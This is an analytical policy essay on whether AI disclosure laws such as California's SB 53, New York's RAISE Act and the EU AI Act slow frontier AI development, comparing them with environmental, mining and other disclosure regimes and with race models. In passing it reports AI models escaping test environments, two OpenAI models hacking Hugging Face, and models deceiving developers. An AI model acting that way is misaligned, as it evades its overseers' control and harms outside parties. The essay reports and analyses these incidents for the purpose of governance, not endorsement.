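The argument that European delays also affect development has some merit, and the Meta dispute is the best test of it. The regulator's request affected training because Meta went without a large supply of European posts until May 2025. During that pause, Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024 and its first Llama 4 models in April 2025. More European text might have made those models somewhat better, especially in European languages, but Meta did not stop training to wait for it.

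Lost revenue could also slow development. Imagine a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and launches a new model there three months late. If its European sales stopped for those three months, it would lose 5% of a year's revenue. The real loss would be smaller, because many customers would keep paying for the older model. A developer that can borrow or raise money from investors could probably cover the gap without shrinking its next training run. Permanent exclusion would cost this developer up to 20% of its revenue every year. It might then buy fewer chips, particularly if investors feared that other governments would follow. The Commission has not excluded any frontier model from the market, so there is no actual case to examine.

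European rules could also delay releases worldwide if developers insisted on launching everywhere on the same day, whether for publicity or to avoid maintaining different versions. Users everywhere would then wait for the European risk assessment. The companies in the table instead split their launches when compliance took longer. Competition gives them good reason to do so, since few would give rivals a three-month head start in America just to keep a single launch date. If the assessment takes only a few extra days, a developer might not think it worth splitting the launch, so the worldwide date could still slip, but a delay that short would barely affect development.

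Binding commitments seem to me the most likely way for the EU to affect work inside the laboratories, if only because a developer would have a reason to accept them.

Suppose the Commission threatened to restrict a model after an escape like the one at OpenAI. The developer could keep its European customers by promising to test future models in stricter isolation, and the Commission could make that promise binding. A laboratory is unlikely to keep a separate, looser test environment for models it won't release in Europe, so its researchers would work under the stricter isolation on every model. Experiments that need internet access might take longer to set up.

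The Commission's leverage depends on whether developers believe it would remove a model from the market. The research exemption gives them a legal argument against removal, and the American government gives them political backing. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026. Removing a leading American model would provoke a much bigger dispute and anger the European businesses that had come to rely on it.

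## The case that disclosure duties leave the pace unchanged

A developer can obey California's SB 53 to the letter and still train its next model as fast as its chips and researchers allow. The view that transparency laws do not affect the pace of development generalizes from that fact. The argument has five premises:

1. No step in development has to wait for an official's decision.
2. The developer writes the standard that the law holds it to.
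3. Most duties apply at release, when the model already has its capabilities.
4. Penalties come only after a developer has broken a duty.
5. Disclosing a danger does not oblige the developer to stop.

If all five are true, a developer that tells the truth about its models never has to slow down. It might still slow down because the paperwork takes up its researchers' time, or because a judge, investor or customer reacts to something it published. The argument therefore also depends on these indirect effects being too small to matter, though its supporters rarely say so.

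### How well the premises hold up

In the three states, the only official step a developer must complete before going ahead is a filing, which New York and Illinois require. Some transparency advocates wanted it this way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* proposed that companies publish safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough. These "would not be subject to regulatory approval", because they were meant for scientists and the public to criticize. In Europe, too, a developer can launch without permission, but the Commission can intervene afterwards.

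Under SB 53, the developer writes its own standard. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticizes the law for requiring companies only to describe what they do about catastrophic risk, not to prove that it works. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law leaves this to companies because they have much of the relevant expertise. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Illinois's audits should help with this from 2028.

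In SB 53, only the transparency report applies at release, so the claim that most duties do is wrong as it stands. A large developer needs a framework from its first frontier-scale training run, and its summaries of risk from internal use cover models it may never release. The state's form for reporting critical safety incidents must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

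The claim still has some support, because the public learns about a particular model only at release. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) describes a voluntary pledge by sixteen companies to assess risks "before and during training", where appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. SB 53's public report on a model comes later. OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend the law's monitoring and reporting duties to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Two models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face without triggering the law.

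The argument can hold even without this premise, because a duty to report during training would slow it only if someone had to read the report before the run could continue.

Penalties come only after a breach, but they still deter, as speeding tickets do, unless they are small, unlikely or easy to avoid. Under SB 53, a developer can avoid a penalty by writing a framework that permits what it wants to do. The act also doesn't let a judge stop a breach in progress, since the only injunctions in the full text in AGORA protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

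The argument depends most on the last premise, that a disclosed danger creates no duty to stop. Stanford Law School notes that SB 53 lets a developer deploy a model that has failed the developer's own safety tests. Brookings, however, says the law's definition of catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. But SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature says that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Its binding clauses contain no general duty of care. A court might find such a duty in other law, which SB 53 leaves intact, but any slowdown would then come from that other law.

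### A merit to some and a fault to others

Supporters of SB 53 tend to present its light touch as a strength. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) promised "well-balanced AI policies" that would protect the public while leaving room for innovation. He did not say that the law would have no effect on the pace of development. Bailey's AEI defence of transparency also treats the absence of detailed rules as a merit.

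*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, comes closest to praising the law for not making anyone wait. It says that choosing disclosure over "pre-deployment approvals" leaves space for experimentation. The foundation also worries that the quarterly summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge" that teaches regulators nothing.

Developers were also fairly relaxed about the law. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic praising its balance of safety and "continued innovation", and Meta calling it a positive step. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after the tech industry lobbied. OpenAI fought SB 1047, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, and backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed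 it. This suggests that the companies expected little delay from SB 53. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company might welcome a law that slowed it down if it expected its rivals to be slowed more.

Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, disagreed that the bill was harmless. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reported his warning that it "risks stifling frontier model development". He objected to vague duties and "operational burdens". The five premises do not address this argument about the cost of compliance.

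Safety advocates mostly accept the same description of the law but regard it as a failing. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom admitting that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said in *Mission Local*, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047 would have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against incidents like the OpenAI hack. *Mission Local* also reported that a state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, although Newsom had written in his signing message that the law would empower the state "to act quickly".

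Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, sounded happier with SB 53 at first. In February 2026 he said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). President Trump was then trying to discourage state regulation, so Wiener may simply have preferred a national SB 53 to nothing. By September he told Mission Local that the veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake and that the bill's critics had been wrong about the risks.

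*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Scott Wiener's office, announced that he and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws had asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research caught up. They would hardly have asked for a voluntary pact if they thought their own laws were already slowing development enough, though they might still believe the laws slow it a little.

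Newsom's administration has since proposed changing most of the features the argument relies on. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are recommendations, so SB 53 still works as it did when Newsom signed it.

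### A dangerous model under SB 53

A fictional developer, Larkspur, illustrates the argument. It has $3 billion in annual revenue and an unreleased frontier model. On 1 March its testers discover that the model can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. The testers record this accurately, and Larkspur continues development.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing, storing or using a model, so Larkspur's worrying test result could count even while the model sits on the company's servers. But Larkspur does not have to tell anyone yet, because the result is not a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

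Larkspur must now do whatever its framework requires for a model with this ability. If Larkspur promised there to halt training, it has to halt. If it promised tighter security around the weights, engineers can improve the security while training continues. Larkspur can also change the framework. If it weakens a promise on 2 March, it has until 1 April to publish the new version and its reasons, and it does not have to convince any official that the reasons are sound.

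Larkspur next wants to use the model internally to write code for its successor. Larkspur must first carry out any review its framework requires for extensive internal use, but it decides what result would rule that use out. It then sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it made, perhaps three months later. By then, the model may have written much of the successor's code.

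The office cannot order Larkspur to stop. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that clause does not mention summaries of risk from internal use. The warning may therefore reach only a few people in the office.

Larkspur may not publicly claim that the model has no dangerous hacking ability, but it may stay silent on the subject. A member of its risk staff who has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger can report it to the attorney general, and Larkspur may not punish them for doing so. The attorney general could then look for a breach of SB 53, but having a dangerous model is not a breach.

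Suppose Larkspur decides in June to sell access to the model. By launch, it must complete any review its framework requires and publish a transparency report on the model, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It doesn't have to publish the report if it never releases the model.

Larkspur has complied throughout and lost only the time its staff spent on reviews and documents. SB 1047 would have barred it from using the model to write its successor's code if there was an unreasonable risk, even if Larkspur had documented the danger honestly.

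### Where the argument is most open to attack

Larkspur had little trouble complying because its framework allowed it to continue. If the framework had promised a halt, that promise would have been enforceable under the law. A developer that writes its own standard can avoid binding itself, but it may already have made strict promises, perhaps to reassure customers or its own researchers. To withdraw one, it must publish a justification that rivals and journalists will read. A defender of the view can reply that a company facing a costly halt would accept some embarrassment. That seems plausible for a delay of months, but less so for a delay of days, when keeping the promise might be less trouble than explaining why the company had dropped it.

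European law counts against the claim that a disclosed danger creates no duty to stop. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to stop if they find a model's risks unacceptable, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe whether or not its developer signed. In Europe, then, the claim has to be narrowed to say only that officials cannot enforce a halt before release. This may still be enough to support the view that disclosure leaves the pace of development unchanged, since Larkspur could go on using the model in California.

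To refute this view, one would have to show that a developer postponed a training run, or withheld a model from its own researchers, because one of these laws required it to, and that it would otherwise have gone ahead. An internal email produced in a lawsuit could show this, as could a Commission decision that made a developer change how it trains its models. A late release or a voluntary slowdown would not be enough. OpenAI's partial training pause in August 2026 would count only if a legal duty, such as the duty to follow its own framework, caused it.

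If the view is right, developers should also tend to rewrite their frameworks when a limit starts to constrain them. These rewrites are easier to observe than delays, because SB 53 requires developers to publish material changes. A developer that quietly delayed an internal project to comply with its framework would leave much less of a public record, so the lack of a known example is only weak evidence that no developer has done so.

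## The case that disclosure slows development indirectly, and the record in other industries

A disclosure law could slow development without making anyone wait for permission, because people may react to what a developer discloses. An investor, customer or legislator who learns something alarming may make trouble for the developer, and a developer that expects trouble may become more careful before anyone reads its disclosures. The argument that disclosure leaves the pace unchanged is based mainly on what the law orders a developer to do, rather than on these reactions.

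The AI laws are too new to show whether disclosure slows development indirectly, so the case rests mostly on older disclosure laws in other industries. Those laws have often changed how companies behave but have seldom made them do less of their main business. The US National Environmental Policy Act has held up projects for years, but it has features that SB 53 lacks.

### From publication to changed conduct

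*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a six-step "action cycle": (1) a law requires disclosure, (2) a company publishes new information, (3) readers take it in, (4) they act on it, (5) the company notices what they do, and (6) it changes its conduct in response. If any step fails, the company carries on as before.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are their clearest success. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Diners saw the grade when they were choosing where to eat, so using it took no extra effort. State report cards on hospitals failed because few patients knew about them or used them to choose a hospital.

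Fung and colleagues assessed eight American disclosure systems and rated three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. They had picked mature, well-studied systems, so the success rate among all disclosure laws is probably lower. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a later book covering eighteen policies, concluded that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive.

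Larkspur, the fictional developer whose model can break into power grids, shows how the cycle might slow AI. Suppose its transparency report mentions the model's hacking ability, and a bank that was about to buy access decides to wait until outside experts have tested the safeguards. Larkspur loses the sale, so it hires outside experts to run those tests before its next release, which takes three weeks. If its own researchers also have to stop working on the model during those weeks, development slows too.

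The case for an indirect slowdown is strongest where it doesn't depend on the bank's reaction, because companies may change their behavior before anything is published. American chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. Fung and colleagues add that safety and environmental officers can use the prospect of disclosure to win support for changes their colleagues had resisted. Larkspur's safety staff, who had asked in vain for another month of testing, could point out that the results would soon be public. A lack of boycotts or lawsuits would therefore not prove that a disclosure law had no effect. This also makes the view hard to test, since a company that delays a model to avoid embarrassment has little reason to announce it.

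### Toxic chemicals

Supporters of disclosure often cite the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India. It requires American manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed chemical every factory releases, but does not limit the amount. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) reports that these reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, with most of the drop in the first five years.

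It is much harder to say how much of that fall the inventory caused. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out that only the factories covered by the inventory reported their releases, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The fall also had other causes, including new controls on toxic air emissions under the Clean Air Act of 1990. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in discharges to surface water. Graham and Miller explain that one had closed, another had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency.

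*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) found that the fall in petroleum refineries' toxic releases was largely a by-product of ordinary pollution rules. Refineries that spent more on controlling other air pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals. Earlier studies had found that polluters' share prices dropped when the toxic-release figures were published, which suggested that investors were punishing them. Bui objected that every company's figures came out on the same day, so the price movements could not be treated as independent. After correcting for this, she found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. She thought disclosure had most likely helped by giving state and local governments data that they used to write stricter rules.

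Disclosure probably did reduce pollution somewhat, but even if it caused the entire decline, the case would offer limited support for the idea that disclosure slows an industry down. American manufacturing output rose by 48% between 1991 and 1999 while reported releases fell. An AI developer under similar pressure could add safeguards to its models and keep training new ones at the same speed.

### Mine safety

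A disclosure rule for mines provides better evidence. Since 2010, American mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, have had to include their safety records in those reports. The records were already on a government website, so the rule only put them where investors would notice them.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to 151 of these companies with mines whose owners did not have to file. After the rule took effect, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% in the mines under the rule, relative to the other mines. Labour productivity, measured only in coal mines, fell by about 0.9%.

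The two groups had followed similar trends for the previous decade and responded alike to a 2006 safety law that covered all mines. That makes it more likely that the disclosure rule caused the difference. Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company reported that inspectors had issued an imminent-danger order, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds' holdings fell more than twice as much when such an order appeared in a company's filing as when it appeared only on the government website.

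This is the best evidence that a pure disclosure rule can slow production, though the slowdown was small. If AI development slowed by 0.9%, a year's progress would take about three extra days. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the AI laws, because government inspectors visited each mine at least twice a year and wrote the citations, while a developer under SB 53 writes its own account of its models.

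### The case that disclosure mostly fails

Two law professors reject mandated disclosure altogether. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) surveyed research on loan terms, medical consent forms, consumer contracts and other disclosures, and concluded that they regularly fail to improve people's decisions. It argues that failure is built into the method because lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to supply it clearly, and readers have to find it, understand it and use it well, and all of this rarely happens together. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

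These effects are hard to settle, as the disagreement over cigarette warnings shows. Ben-Shahar and Schneider credit the fall in smoking mainly to taxes, bans in places like offices and restaurants, and changed social attitudes. They doubt that packet warnings did much. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report shaped SB 53, think stronger warnings than the single line required in 1966 could have changed smokers' behaviour more. But they too say that transparency alone is not enough, because tobacco companies misled the public even when good evidence was available.

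The professors' argument applies less well to frontier AI. They write about ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment. The likely readers of a frontier AI framework are regulators, journalists, rival laboratories and analysts who read such documents for a living, so the framework is more like a company's financial report. In *Defending Disclosure*, a reply to the two professors in The Regulatory Review, Eric Orts of the Wharton School cites financial reporting as a case where disclosure probably does reduce fraud.

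One of their warnings does apply to frontier AI. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem and so delay stricter rules. If that happened after SB 53, the law would help keep development fast.

### A law that demands only a study

The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, shows that a duty to write a document can hold up work for years. Since 1970, it has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. An agency that learns a project will destroy a wetland can still approve it after finishing the study.

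Suppose a company needs a federal permit to build a power line across federal land. The agency in charge announces that it will prepare an environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of environmental study. It writes a draft, takes public comments, publishes a final version and then decides on the permit. The company can't build on that land until then. If opponents think the study overlooked a nesting ground, they can sue the agency and ask a judge to halt the work until the study is corrected. The judge could stop construction because the study was inadequate, even without having a view on the power line itself.

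The threat of a lawsuit can lengthen an agency's review even if nobody sues. ACORE's *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, from a renewable energy association, explains that agencies spend extra time trying to "litigation-proof" their reviews. They may have good reason to, since the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favours free markets, reported a correlation between the time agencies spent on their documents and their success in court. Careful agencies might win more often for other reasons, but an official who sees that pattern has little incentive to hurry.

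The often-cited figure of four and a half years for an environmental impact statement is an average of 1,276 cases from 2010 to 2018, measured from the first notice to the agency's decision (White House Council on Environmental Quality, 2020). The median was 3.5 years, because a few very slow cases pulled up the average. The council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 cases and counts only the time to the final statement. Agencies finished 542 of them within two years, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The median for statements published in 2024 was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 in 2019. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, but the council considered it too early to measure the effect.

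The Council on Environmental Quality estimates that about 99% of reviews take a shorter form than the full environmental impact statement, which is for the most complex cases. The middle tier, an environmental assessment, took an average of 9.6 months for transport projects that started and finished one between 2021 and 2023.

People also dispute how much of the time counts as delay, since a project might have spent those years waiting for money or other permits anyway. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports environmental regulation, reviews more than 40 documents in *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of “Delays”* and attributes most delays to tight budgets and poor coordination between agencies. It cites a 2011 report by Congress's research service, which found that factors outside the NEPA process caused delay 68% to 84% of the time, depending on the agency.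 It also cites a 2023 study of the Forest Service, in which the two longer kinds of review took up about a fifth of the planned time for carrying out a project. The council's figures can't settle the dispute because they include every kind of pause, even those the applicant caused.

The headline figures therefore overstate the delay that NEPA causes. Still, a fifth of a ten-year project is two years, which is a lot for a law that requires only a study. NEPA is also partly responsible for the delays blamed on tight budgets, because a short-staffed office can hold up a power line only when the builders have to wait for its work.

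A project has to wait for a NEPA study only if it needs a federal agency's land, money or approval. A frontier developer is in much the same position as a company that needs none of these, because no agency has to approve a training run. Requiring a NEPA-style study would add paperwork, but the developer could start the run before the study was finished.

### When a disclosure law causes delay

These cases suggest two ways for a disclosure law to slow an activity. NEPA's way has three conditions:

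1. Some step has to wait for the document.
2. Someone other than the writer can judge whether the document is good enough.
3. A court or an official can halt the work if it isn't.

The first condition alone is not enough. A 1988 law makes American employers give 60 days' notice before closing a large workplace. The employer has to wait, but only for those 60 days, and Fung and colleagues found few documented cases in which an employer then changed its mind. By contrast, a NEPA study can take years because the agency can always examine something more, and a judge may later rule that it should have.

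| Condition | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step has to wait for the document | Release waits for the transparency report. Training and internal use wait only if the developer's framework says so. | As in California, but work in the state also waits for a filed disclosure statement. | Release waits for a full risk assessment. Signatories promise to stop development if they find the risks unacceptable. |
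| Someone else can judge whether it is good enough | Barely. The framework must cover ten topics, but the law sets no minimum standard of safety. | Barely, though the developer must describe each topic "in detail". | Yes. The AI Office can object that the developer has not reduced a risk enough. |
| A court or an official can halt the work | No. The attorney general can seek fines. | No. The amended act dropped injunctions. | Partly. The Commission can restrict sales in Europe but has no express power to stop training elsewhere. |

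The EU comes closest, but its code gives campaigners no equivalent of a NEPA lawsuit. Neither California's act nor New York's lets a judge block a model's release because its transparency report lacks detail, so a developer has little reason to spend an extra year perfecting the report.

Disclosure can also work through outside pressure, as it did on mine owners. For this to slow a company down, the people who read the disclosures must have power over the company and want it to slow down, and slowing down must be easier for the company than satisfying them in other ways. All three AI regimes could meet these conditions in principle, because all three give information to people who might use it. But investors in an AI company may well want it to go faster. Mortgage disclosure shows that pressure can lead companies to do more of something. When American banks had to publish figures on whom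 they lent to, by race, income and neighbourhood, campaigners used the figures to demand more lending to minorities, and the banks lent more.

Readers also need disclosures they can compare. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for another tool when there is no agreed way to measure a risk. Under SB 53, each developer sets its own capability thresholds, so a customer can't easily tell which of two developers is more dangerous. If a customer does complain, the developer can usually offer closer monitoring or tighter safeguards, which cost it less than pausing research. A pause is more likely when the testing itself is dangerous, for instance because a model keeps escaping its test environment.

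The mortgage law's effect was also strengthened by another law, under which regulators consider a bank's lending figures before they approve its merger with a competitor. Researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. A government could similarly make a permit or public contract depend on what an AI developer has disclosed. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code do not create such a link, but another law could add one without amending them.

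## The case that disclosure could speed up the race

Rival laboratories also read a developer's disclosures, and they may respond by working faster or taking fewer precautions. If so, a transparency law could speed up the development it was meant to make safer. The formal argument for this comes from game theory and predates all of the AI laws.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A less capable team can therefore catch up by skipping precautions.

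The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose Larkspur has one rival, another fictional developer called Teasel. The maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. Larkspur draws a capability of 1.5 and Teasel draws 1.2.

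If each company knows only its own capability, both do best by setting safety at half their capability. Larkspur knows that Teasel's capability could be anything from 0 to 2, so under this rule Teasel's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This makes Larkspur's chance of winning equal to its own score, up to a score of 1. With safety at 0.75, it expects to win 75% of the time and to avoid disaster in 75% of those wins, for an average payoff of 0.56. Raising safety to 1 or cutting it to 0.5 would reduce the payoff to 0.5. Larkspur therefore keeps safety at 0.75 and wins with a score of 0.75 to Teasel's 0.6, at a 25% risk of disaster.

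Now suppose both companies know both capabilities. Teasel could score 1.2 by dropping every precaution, so Larkspur has to cut its safety to about 0.3 to be sure of winning, which raises the risk of disaster to 70%. If Larkspur were much further ahead, the same knowledge would make the race safer, because Larkspur could take every precaution and still win.

| Capabilities of Larkspur and Teasel | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both know both |
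|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.9 and 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

On average, then, sharing information makes this race more dangerous, but the result depends on how much the companies mind losing and how widely their capabilities vary. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a lower risk when capabilities are public (42%) than when they are private (56%).

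### When information makes a race safer

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states to develop dangerous military technology, in which luck also affects who wins. A "decisiveness" setting controls how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A competitor that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88% of the time at 20.

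When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a competitor little, even if it knows its rival is close. Public information then does more good than harm, because it stops competitors that are far behind from gambling on a race they are unlikely to win. In the main numerical example, sharing information reduces the risk if decisiveness (how much a lead, rather than luck, determines the winner) is below 6 and increases it above that. At 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

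Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can backfire. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented the rush, although a single case chosen to illustrate a model is weak evidence for it.

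It is hard to say where frontier AI falls on this scale. According to the paper, decisiveness is likely to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and competitors expect rapid progress. Both are true of the leading laboratories in 2026, which suggests that revealing capabilities could be dangerous. But the race may not have a single winner. Several laboratories sell competing models at the same time, and one that falls behind can take the lead within months.

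### More risk is not the same as more speed

Both models describe how much risk competitors take but don't measure how quickly they finish. The score is the closest thing to a measure of speed. In the Larkspur example, making capabilities public raises the winner's average score from 0.67 to 0.75, but the whole gain comes from skipped precautions. A real developer that skips a month of safety tests may release its model a month earlier, but its next model will arrive sooner only if the tests were holding up the researchers or using computing power they needed.

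The models also leave out the most obvious way to speed up, which is to spend more. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold each competitor's budget fixed, so a laboratory that learns of a rival's success cannot respond by buying more chips. In the space race, which they use as an example, a rival's public demonstration did prompt faster progress. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then revived the delayed programme and put their first satellite into orbit four months later.

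### Showing rivals what is possible

An AI developer could cause a similar reaction by revealing that its model can do something rivals had thought was years away. Those rivals would then know that the problem was solvable and might move researchers onto it. The transparency reports that SB 53 requires seem unlikely to have this effect, because they come out when the developer releases the model. Developers already advertise their models' abilities at launch to attract customers, and rivals can buy access and run their own tests. The report probably speeds rivals up by a few days at most.

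Rivals would learn more from early news of unreleased models. However, SB 53 keeps summaries of the risks from internal use out of public records, and under the EU code developers send their six-month plans to the AI Office. If California adopted OpenAI's proposal to extend reporting to models still in training, and made those reports public, rivals could learn of a breakthrough months earlier. Sending the reports to officials confidentially would avoid most of that problem.

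A voluntary disclosure in November 2026 came closer to a Sputnik moment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, announced that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, said in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. Rival laboratories may have been less surprised, since they could see how much AI was helping their own researchers.

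### Passing on methods

METR's announcement revealed to rivals how fast Anthropic was moving but left out much of how it did so. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing researchers, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

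Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe publicly, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A competitor that learned from this evidence where Anthropic's biggest gains had come from could focus its own researchers and chips on the same areas without repeating Anthropic's failed experiments.

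Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and said it would be useful to other developers. She refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

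The redactions show that a leading developer thought this information was worth protecting, but not how much time it would have saved anyone. METR's findings suggest that the savings would be limited. METR guessed that about 80% of the recent acceleration was due to AI helping with the research. A rival could copy some of Anthropic's ways of using AI, but it would also need models about as good as Anthropic's, which it could not get from a report.

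The Soviet atomic bomb programme gives a rough upper bound on how much time disclosure could save a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying probably brought the programme forward by a year or two. Those spies were deliberately collecting secrets, while an AI developer's lawyers can remove secrets from a document before rivals see it. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets without the state's permission and doesn't require the kind of detail Anthropic withheld from METR. Companies can also leave such detail out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal evidence, some of which the report only summarized. Under the present laws, disclosure might save a rival a few weeks in an unusual case, but usually no time at all.

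Passing methods to a weaker competitor could add to the danger even if the leader moved no faster. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up could add another risky deployment.

Redaction reduces this problem but also makes disclosure less useful. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave more reason to worry, because the company's central estimate was only just short of double and it considered a higher figure plausible. After seeing the private version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold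 by July.

Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of METR's access and suggested that Congress obtain the full report. Legislators could then check the evidence without revealing it to competitors, though sharing the report with more people would increase the chance of a leak.

### Showing rivals one's safeguards

The race models suggest a reason why disclosure might slow developers down instead. Larkspur cuts its safety level because it fears that Teasel will do the same. If Larkspur could see that Teasel was keeping strict safeguards, and trusted it to continue, Larkspur could keep its own. Rivals can learn about a developer's safeguards from its frontier AI framework, whereas the models deal with rivals learning about each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately, and warn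 that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires.

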